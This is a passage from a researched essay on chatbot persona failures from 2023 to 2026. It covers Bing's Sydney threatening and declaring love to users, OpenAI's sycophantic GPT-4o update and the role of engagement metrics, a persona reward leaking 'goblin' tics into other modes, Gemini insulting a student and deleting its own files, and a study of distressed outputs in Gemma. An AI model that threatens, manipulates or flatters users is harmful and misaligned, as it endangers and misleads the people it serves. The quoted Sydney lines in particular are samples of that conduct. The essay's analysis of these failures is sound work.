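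Von Hagen's exchange turned hostile fastest. BGR's *ChatGPT in Microsoft Bing threatens user* recounts that five days after posting the rules, he asked the chatbot what it knew about him and for its honest opinion of him. It listed his public details correctly. It then called him talented and curious, "but also a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023). Von Hagen asked whether it cared more about protecting its rules or about not harming him. It answered, "My rules are more important than not harming you", and he posted the reply under the title *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*. NDTV reports that in another exchange he claimed to have the "hacker abilities" to shut it down, and it said it doubted this.

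Other users saw similar behaviour. Tom's Hardware asked the chatbot who had harmed it, and it named Liu and von Hagen. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", before the message disappeared. The chatbot could only search the web and write text, so it could not carry out its threats.

### Why the conversations went wrong

Microsoft attributed the chatbot's behaviour to long sessions in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post of 15 February. The company wrote that in sessions of "15 or more questions", the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Parakhin wrote on Twitter that over a long conversation the model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern of the text,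 so an argument led to more arguing. At times it predicted the user's next line instead of writing its own.

Roose's transcript fits this well. The speech about wanting to be alive is in the sixteenth reply, just past Microsoft's threshold. The chatbot's replies also became a pattern that was easy to continue. Sixteen of the last 21 contain the same three questions, "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" Others reversed Roose's own sentences. When he wrote "i promise you, i am not in love with you!", the chatbot answered, "I promise you, you are in love with me!"

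But length can't explain the chatbot's behavior after only a handful of questions from O'Brien, or its threat to a user who had asked for an opinion. It doesn't fully explain Roose's case either. The advice about rakes came in the fifty-ninth reply, when the model should have been most confused, yet it was coherent, which shows that a search question could still bring back the search assistant.

The users' own prompts may have led to these responses. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared love, but that in general, the more a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it moves from reality. This explains the shadow self, since Roose introduced the concept, asked for an unfiltered performance and praised the result. It also explains part of von Hagen's exchange, because asking the chatbot to weigh its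 rules against his safety invites a dramatic answer.

This explanation works less well for the chatbot's declaration of love. Roose had asked for a secret and been friendly, so some confession was likely, but he hadn't suggested romance and he spent much of the next hour trying to change the subject. Asking the chatbot to account for its mistakes didn't invite a remark about the questioner's teeth either. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection of examples by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, includes a conversation that began even more innocently, with a user asking where the film *Avatar 2* was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, and when the user disagreed, it told them, "You have not been a good user".

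Roose wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which a machine seduces a human, and a reader of von Hagen's post suggested something similar about the threats. Both suggestions are versions of the role-play account. The plot of Roose's conversation does resemble such fiction, with a hidden name, a wish to be human and a plan to steal nuclear codes. The quarrels over *Avatar 2* and O'Brien's looks are more like internet arguments, but the same account covers them if the model was imitating forum posts. However, some text somewhere resembles almost anything a chatbot could write, so imitation doesn't explain why this chatbot wrote like this so readily. ChatGPT was also trained on novels and forums, and O'Brien reported that it was far less likely to insult anyone.

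Web search is the best explanation for the threats to von Hagen. The chatbot could look him up and find his posts about its rules, and it brought those posts up itself. O'Brien's conversation looks similar, because the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes. Willison's timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* lists another such case from 14 February, when Ars Technica reported that the chatbot "loses its mind" after reading one of the site's articles about it.

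Search explains little of Roose's conversation, where the visible results were about Jung and rakes. It also supplied only the subject of the threats, since a well-trained assistant that found von Hagen's posts could have mentioned them neutrally. Similar hostility may also have appeared before there was any coverage to find. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it allegedly replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them.

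Hubinger was surprised at "how bad the fine-tuning" appeared to be. In the comments on Hubinger's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested this was because Microsoft had received a GPT-4 model without the reinforcement learning on human preferences that had made ChatGPT polite, and had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. Such fine-tuning gives a model little practice at recovering once a conversation has gone wrong, whereas reinforcement learning can penalise the model's own bad replies.

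Gwern pointed to a long presentation in which Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI for the model, described testing, classifying and fine-tuning but never mentioned reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Microsoft has confirmed that the model was GPT-4, as Gwern had theorized, but not that it lacked reinforcement learning, so Gwern's later statement that a "non-RLHFed GPT-4" had been confirmed goes too far.

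Hubinger considered the more worrying possibility that larger models might be harder to rid of such behaviour. The finished GPT-4 is evidence against a simple version of this idea, because OpenAI released it in ChatGPT in March 2023, after more training, and it did not become known for threatening people.

Hurried training is the only one of these explanations that covers all the exchanges, and the only one that accounts for why Bing behaved so differently from ChatGPT. But it doesn't predict what would trigger this behavior. Identifying the triggers still requires the other explanations: Roose's long, leading conversation, and the material about itself that the chatbot found when von Hagen gave his name.

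There is little sign that engagement tuning caused the chatbot's behavior. When Roose asked how it felt about its rules, it said they helped it be "entertaining, and engaging", so Microsoft may well have requested a lively persona. But no public evidence shows that the company trained the model on how long people kept chatting, as Chai did. The chatbot also begged Roose at one point to end the conversation, which would be unexpected from a system trained to prolong it.

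### Turn limits, refusals and conversation styles

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. The company said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft began raising the limits within a week. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), OnMSFT (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* reported several of the increases, and Microsoft announced the last increase below in its release notes.

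| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| Later that year | 20 | 200 |
| Later still | 30 | 300 |

A five-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation when he asked to see the chatbot's rules, long before he mentioned Jung. A thirty-turn limit would have allowed the chatbot's speech about being alive but not its declaration of love. By the time Microsoft allowed thirty turns, it was therefore relying on more than the limit, and it said it was improving the model as it went.

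The limit did much less to prevent exchanges like O'Brien's and von Hagen's, which had turned hostile within a few questions. To address these, Microsoft made the chatbot refuse some questions. Mollman reports that when asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it now answered with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". It gave the same answer to many other questions, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023).

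Users objected quickly, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Microsoft acknowledged that many people wanted longer chats again, both to search more effectively and to "interact with the chat feature better". Some complaints were practical, since planning a trip can easily take more than five questions. Other users missed Sydney, and some accused Microsoft of lobotomising it. The technology writer Ben Thompson had called meeting Sydney "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". In the first week, Microsoft had noticed that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen.

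Microsoft responded to this demand about two weeks after the restrictions by letting users choose among three conversation styles. "Precise" gave shorter answers that stayed close to search results, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" fell between them. Parakhin said that the styles used differently trained models as well as different prompts. In the same update, Microsoft said it had changed behaviour that had "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive, and that replies should now be "more engaging".

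In O'Brien's article, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called it "disingenuous" of Microsoft to suggest that the failures were "just a matter of tone", since the chatbot had also defamed people. The invented murder evidence supports that criticism, because a false accusation is just as damaging in a friendly tone. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad cases were "literally a handful" among about a million testers, and that the company did not regret testing in public. Scott went further and said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Parakhin claimed that the earlier trials had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type". If Gupta's complaint was genuine, Microsoft could have discovered at least some of these problems on its own support forum.

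### Sydney after 2023

In a November 2024 retrospective, Willison called Bing's chatbot "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI". The word "manipulative" fits what the chatbot wrote, but there is no evidence that it was following a plan, and Roose, its best-known target, was never persuaded. In February 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Sydney was "a warning shot". Gwern has since objected that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because someone who isn't already worried will see only a minor bug that Microsoft patched. Both readings fit the facts, since this particular failure was fairly easy to suppress, but a large company had released the model despite a reported warning from the people who made it.

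The publicity has had a longer effect. Developers collect web pages to train new models, and from February 2023 those pages included Roose's transcript, thousands of screenshots and much commentary. Gwern predicted at the time that any future model trained on such data would contain an "easily-located 'Sydney' concept", a ready-made character that a conversation could evoke. About a year and a half later, Gwern noted reports of Sydney-like personas in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot, and thought both were "possibly downstream" of the original chats. Copilot is weak evidence because it is the renamed Bing chatbot and can search the web.

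A test from August 2024 is more convincing. A Twitter user known as xlr8harder prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to write as Sydney, and it produced a rant about Kevin Roose. Meta had no part in building Bing's chatbot, so the model very probably learned the character and its hostility towards Roose from text that people had published about the episode. Since a base model will imitate almost anyone on request, the rant doesn't show that finished assistants drift towards Sydney unprompted. But it does mean that Microsoft alone can no longer retire the persona. Even if the company removed every mention of Sydney from its training data, other developers would still collect the coverage, and a chatbot with web search could read it without being trained on it.

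## 2025 to 2026: ChatGPT's personality updates

OpenAI has acknowledged training ChatGPT on users' reactions, though there is no public evidence that Microsoft did so with Bing's chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's manner many times since, and some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, which others had found sycophantic.

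### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single updated model. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the latest version, but that it was still working out how to measure and explain the differences between versions.

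The April 2025 update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though they can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

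A small calculation shows how a reward for approval can change which reply wins. Suppose Nadia asks ChatGPT whether her first novel is ready to send to literary agents. A candid reply praises the dialogue but points out that the plot stalls halfway through. A flattering reply calls the book stunning and urges her to send it tonight. Let Q be the score from the primary reward, A the chance of a thumbs-up, and w the weight on approval:

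R = (1 − w) × Q + w × A

With invented numbers, the two replies might score as follows:

| Reply | Q | A | R when w = 0.2 | R when w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The candid reply leads by 0.30 on Q, and the flattering one leads by 0.40 on A. They tie when w = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.40), or about 0.43. Above that weight, training pushes the model towards flattery.

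The threshold also depends on how far apart the primary reward scores the two replies. If another change to training halved the candid reply's lead on Q to 0.15, the flattering reply would win at any weight above 0.27. Suppose the weight on approval starts at 0.2. Neither raising it to 0.3 nor halving the lead would alone make the flattering reply win, but doing both would, because 0.3 is above 0.27. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, whose early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they tipped the balance. The company has not published the weights it gave to each signal.

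The update went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Some of the expert testers who try each new model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and released the update.

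The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The release note mentioned better memory and problem-solving, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but users noticed larger changes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT saw "potential" in the plan. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These responses are probably more dangerous than praise for a bad business idea, since someone furious with a sibling may not notice that the chatbot would have agreed with the sibling too.

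By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, announce even subtle changes, and block releases over personality problems even when A/B tests look good. The last promise most directly addresses the April decision, when someone had noticed the problem but OpenAI went with the numbers instead.

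### Return visits as a measure of success

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, give engagement a larger part in that decision than OpenAI does. OpenAI attributes the release only to positive signals from users. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said that one version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

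Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023, when OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it at all. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

On this account, OpenAI used an engagement metric to choose between finished versions, whereas Chai had trained a model to predict engagement for each reply. A metric has less influence over the persona when it is used to choose among a few versions than when it is used in training, but it can still determine which version is chosen when they differ in how much they flatter people.

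The two accounts also differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The team thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal test result, but in that case OpenAI understated the warning with the phrase "slightly off".

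The reporting also suggests that the new thumbs-up reward was not the only cause. In March 2025, before HH was released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. In April, OpenAI restored GG, its update from late March. Altman wrote after the HH release that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that OpenAI considered too agreeable.

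On 4 August 2025, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*. "Our goal isn’t to hold your attention", the company wrote, adding that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it said that it does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

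These aims are compatible, since a person can visit every day for two minutes. But a return visit doesn't prove that the chatbot was useful. Someone may return because only the chatbot agrees that their colleagues are plotting against them. People were more likely to return to HH than to the alternatives, so OpenAI's remedy of looking beyond short-term feedback would not have been enough if "long-term" had meant only whether people came back.

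In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Four employees described the message to The New York Times. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company can meet such a target without flattering users, for example by improving search or attracting people in new countries. But Turley also wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. That made its persona part of the growth problem while OpenAI was also training the model to respond better to people in distress. There is no evidence that the company responded by rewarding return visits in training.

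### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5, a safer model than GPT-4o, on 7 August 2025. Its replies were less validating and more likely to challenge delusional ideas. OpenAI made it the default and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning.

Complaints filled Reddit almost immediately, some from people who had built their work around particular models and others about the loss of a persona. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and described its "warmth and understanding that felt... human". Altman announced GPT-4o's return within days and called its sudden removal a mistake. It came back only for paying users, and he said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

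OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone.

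That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, converts it to about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if it meant 0.1% of those, the figure would be about 800,000. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and most users don't pay, so the share among those who could choose it must have been higher.

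GPT-4o's defenders argued that GPT-5.2, then the newest model, was no substitute. They found it colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. "Every model can say, 'I love you.' But most are just saying it", one wrote on X, adding that only GPT-4o had made them feel it. When Altman was a guest on the podcast TBPN, thousands of messages about GPT-4o appeared in the live chat. GPT-4o remained available to software developers, and some people tried to build their own copies by using it to train another model.

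Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that someone who relied on it could grieve for it as for a friend. A person's report that talking to GPT-4o helped them through a depression is hard to dismiss. But such users' satisfaction doesn't show whether the model was good for users in general, because OpenAI had already learned that people rate flattering replies highly. The same persona can also comfort one person and reinforce another's delusion. By the time OpenAI retired the model, several families had sued the company over deaths that they linked to ChatGPT.

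The users' complaint about notice is easier to accept. Platformer had argued in August that people deserve at least several months to move from one model to another, unless the old one could cause catastrophic harm. GPT-4o's users got 15 days, although they had known since August that its return might be temporary. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some other models. In May 2026, it gave 90 days' notice to users of its reasoning model o3 and 30 days to users of GPT-4.5, according to its release notes.

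### Selectable personalities

After the April rollback, OpenAI wrote that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of personalities. Later in 2025, it introduced the first set, which included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. By November, the menu had eight entries, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) lists as Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. OpenAI had renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient.

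OpenAI also began testing separate controls for warmth, brevity and emoji use. When a user asks for a particular tone in conversation, ChatGPT can offer to save it as a preference. The change then applies to all of the user's chats, including ongoing ones.

These menus give users more say over the persona, but the company still sets the default, which most people presumably leave alone. GPT-5.1 made that default warmer. OpenAI demonstrated the new tone with a message from someone who had spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and worried that everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5's reply offered sympathy, explained that people overestimate how much others notice, and suggested keeping a stain remover at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking's reply was also reassuring, but added that "honestly they probably respected that you powered through". The model had no information about these colleagues.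 The invention is very mild, and many friends would say the same, but OpenAI presented it as an improvement only six months after promising to guard against replies that put pleasing people ahead of honesty.

### The "Nerdy" reward and the goblins

A selectable personality also needs training, because the model has to learn to follow the instructions that define it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the training for one personality changed the way ChatGPT wrote for everyone.

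The Nerdy personality's system prompt instructed the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor", to celebrate knowledge and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". During reinforcement learning, a separate reward signal scored replies on how well they fitted this style, and nobody intended it to favour particular words.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in several replies asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words were harmless and the increases didn't seem alarming, so OpenAI didn't pursue the matter until GPT-5.4, when the words became much more common.

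A second investigation found that they clustered in conversations with the Nerdy personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other personalities together produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of the mentions. Per response, Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt alone could explain some of this, since a playful mentor persona may well mention goblins without any training to do so. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the replies with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how large it was.

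The company then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt. Mentions remained far rarer without it, but they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 10 to 40 per thousand replies with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1 to 0.4 per thousand without it.

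This can happen because the model uses the same parameters with and without the prompt. An adjustment that makes a word more likely in one condition can therefore make it more likely in the other.

The habit could also spread through training data. Suppose two explanations of a software bug are equally clear, but only one includes "a little goblin" that eats the computer's memory. The Nerdy reward scores that explanation slightly higher, so the model becomes more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on these examples makes a model even more likely to use the word, and it may do so when nobody has asked for a nerdy persona. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overrepresented, but most mentions of frogs were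 legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning them.

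A company that trains several personas into one model therefore can't assume that a reward meant for one persona will affect only that persona, or that removing a persona from the menu will remove what the model learned from it. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model again without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test. But the parallel rise in both conditions is hard to explain unless the reward's effect spread beyond the Nerdy persona.

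Mentions of goblins were also easy to count. If the reward had instead favoured slightly more flattery, or slightly more reluctance to end a conversation, a word search would not have found the change. It is unclear whether such traits would spread as readily as a word did. To rule this out, a company would have to test for them in every mode, including those it had not meant to change.

### The adult mode

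In 2021, OpenAI banned developers from using its models for "adult content" after its staff debated Replika, which had been using OpenAI's technology. In October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" around ChatGPT and would allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

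In January 2026, OpenAI said it was still making progress on a version of ChatGPT for adults and had introduced software in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. It delayed the launch twice. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 25 March that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the company wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, the adult version still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

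Much of the public discussion concerned age checks, which would keep children out of adult mode. The goblin case suggests that the mode's behaviour could also spread into other conversations. If OpenAI had rewarded a seductive manner in adult mode, it would have needed to check that a student asking for help with an essay didn't get a trace of it. A filter could catch explicit text far more easily than a change in warmth. OpenAI has not publicly connected the two cases.

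### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2

During 2026, OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's default tone, sometimes in opposite directions. On 22 January, it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. On 10 February, another update made its replies "more measured and grounded in tone". GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March, produced fewer caveats and dead ends that might interrupt a conversation.

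Two weeks later, OpenAI reduced what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You’ll never believe…". These lines may well have increased engagement, since they closely resemble the hints at something more to come that kept people talking longest after a goodbye in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. OpenAI did not explain how ChatGPT had acquired the habit. The model could have learned it from training that rewarded continued conversation, or from the many headlines and advertisements that use the same trick.

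ChatGPT still often ends a reply with an offer. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) presents an answer about cycling to the beach as an example of the new model's more focused style. The answer ends by offering to watch the weather forecast and asking, "Want me to?" This invites another message, but it also proposes something useful, and the user can ignore it without missing anything withheld from the answer.

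By then, a billion people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol would offer a correction when "simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", and PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October that the company was increasingly emphasizing getting ChatGPT to contradict users when warranted. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* describes users who considered the chatbot as sycophantic as ever in September 2026, but the reporter tried five times to get flattery from it, and the results suggested otherwise. Five attempts by one person are weak evidence, particularly about sycophancy that builds up over weeks of conversation. The complaints are also weak evidence, since people rarely post well-judged answers online.

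OpenAI has also given teenagers a different persona. It trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic role-play with users believed to be under 18 and presenting itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes the product that followed on 18 August, which avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. OpenAI applies it to every user it detects as under 18.

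This again requires one model to behave differently depending on the user. OpenAI also has separate protections and tests for under-18s, so it does not rely on the model alone to keep the two personas apart. Giving a teenager the adult persona would be the more serious mistake, because a 14-year-old could end up in a romantic role-play. An adult who got the persona meant for teenagers would find ChatGPT a little stiff.

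OpenAI now has another way to separate chat from work, which is to tune a version of its model for Chat alone. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol runs only in ChatGPT's Chat section, and the company left the version behind Codex and its other work tools unchanged. On 24 November 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported a similar rollout for the next generation, a GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for Chat, with gains in image understanding, instruction following and web research. Tuning a separate version should keep a chatty manner out of programming work more reliably than a prompt does, as long as OpenAI doesn't train the work model on the chat model's replies.

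## 2024 to 2026: Hostile, despairing and ecstatic output from Gemini, Grok and Claude

ChatGPT's most criticised updates made it too agreeable, but some of its competitors produced stranger output. Google's Gemini told a student to die and, in other conversations, called itself a disgrace dozens of times in a row. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Copies of Anthropic's Claude, connected to each other without a task, ended up exchanging blessings. Instructions that xAI wrote for Grok help explain its posts, but there is no sign that anyone asked for the output from Gemini or Claude.

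### Gemini tells a student to die

In November 2024, Gemini sent a hostile reply to Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan who was using it for homework about ageing. According to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student*, his questions were about how older adults earn money after retirement, and the reply followed a request to verify a fact. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the reply, which began, "This is for you, human." It called Reddy "a waste of time and resources" and "a burden on society", and ended, "Please die. Please."

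Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that it was taking action to prevent similar output. That doesn't identify a cause, and "non-sensical" is an odd word for a fluent message clearly aimed at its reader. The role-play account explains slightly more. Many fictional machines address contemptuous speeches to "human", and people do call the elderly a burden on society, so part of the wording may have come from the homework. But this is guesswork about a single reply, and it doesn't explain why a request to check a fact would produce such a character.

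### Gemini calls itself a disgrace

In the next episode, Gemini repeatedly called itself a failure, and the repetition made the behavior easier to study. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports from June to early August 2025. In a June screenshot, Gemini called itself a fool and wrote that after all its mistakes it could "no longer be trusted". Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a failure* reports that Gemini then deleted the code files it had created.

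The best-known case came from a Reddit user who wanted help with a software bug. The PC Gamer article *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* recounts that after several failed attempts, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species. It extended the list to "all possible and impossible universes", then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

The users in these sessions were programming, not seeking company or role-play. On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google's AI Studio, blamed an "annoying infinite looping bug" and added that "Gemini is not having that bad of a day". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had made interim updates while working on a permanent fix, according to Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders*.

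Kilpatrick's explanation fits the 86 repetitions, since a model that has already written a sentence ten times is very likely to write it again. But looping doesn't explain why the model repeated that sentence rather than a neutral one such as "Let me try that again". It also doesn't explain the earlier insults, which escalated without repeating.

### Measuring distress in Gemma and Gemini

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested how general the problem was by putting nine models from seven families through conversations designed to elicit frustrated responses. The models included Google's Gemini and Gemma. All three researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, so they were testing a competitor's products, but anyone can download Gemma and repeat the experiments on it.

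In most of the tests, the model received an unsolvable number puzzle, and the user replied to every answer with something like "No, that's not right. Try again." The conversations lasted either three or eight turns. In other tests, the user rejected answers to ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, or insulted the model.

Claude Sonnet 4 rated 4,000 responses from each model for expressed frustration, from 0 to 10. A score of 1 or 2 meant a mild apology. A response that scored 5 or 6 read, "Why is my brain struggling?" The highest-scoring responses deteriorated into capitals, sad faces and runs of meaningless numbers. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, came within one point of Claude's rating for 78% of a sample of 260 responses, so the result doesn't depend much on using Anthropic's model as the judge.

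Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle", but unlike Gemma it stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most extreme output was "FORBIDDEN!", written in the middle of a calculation.

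Soligo and colleagues then looked for the stage of training that caused the distressed responses. They cut 20 of Gemma's distressed responses short at the first emotional words, and also cut the puzzle responses at 20 tokens, while the text was still neutral. They paraphrased these openings to remove Gemma's style, then had base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue them. From the neutral openings, the finished Gemma produced highly frustrated text in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo.

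On text questions, 14% of the base OLMo model's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 8% for base Gemma and 5% for base Qwen. All three models could therefore already write this way after pretraining. Later training suppressed the tendency in OLMo and strengthened it in Gemma. The researchers couldn't identify what caused the difference because they had no access to Google's training data or to intermediate versions of Gemma.

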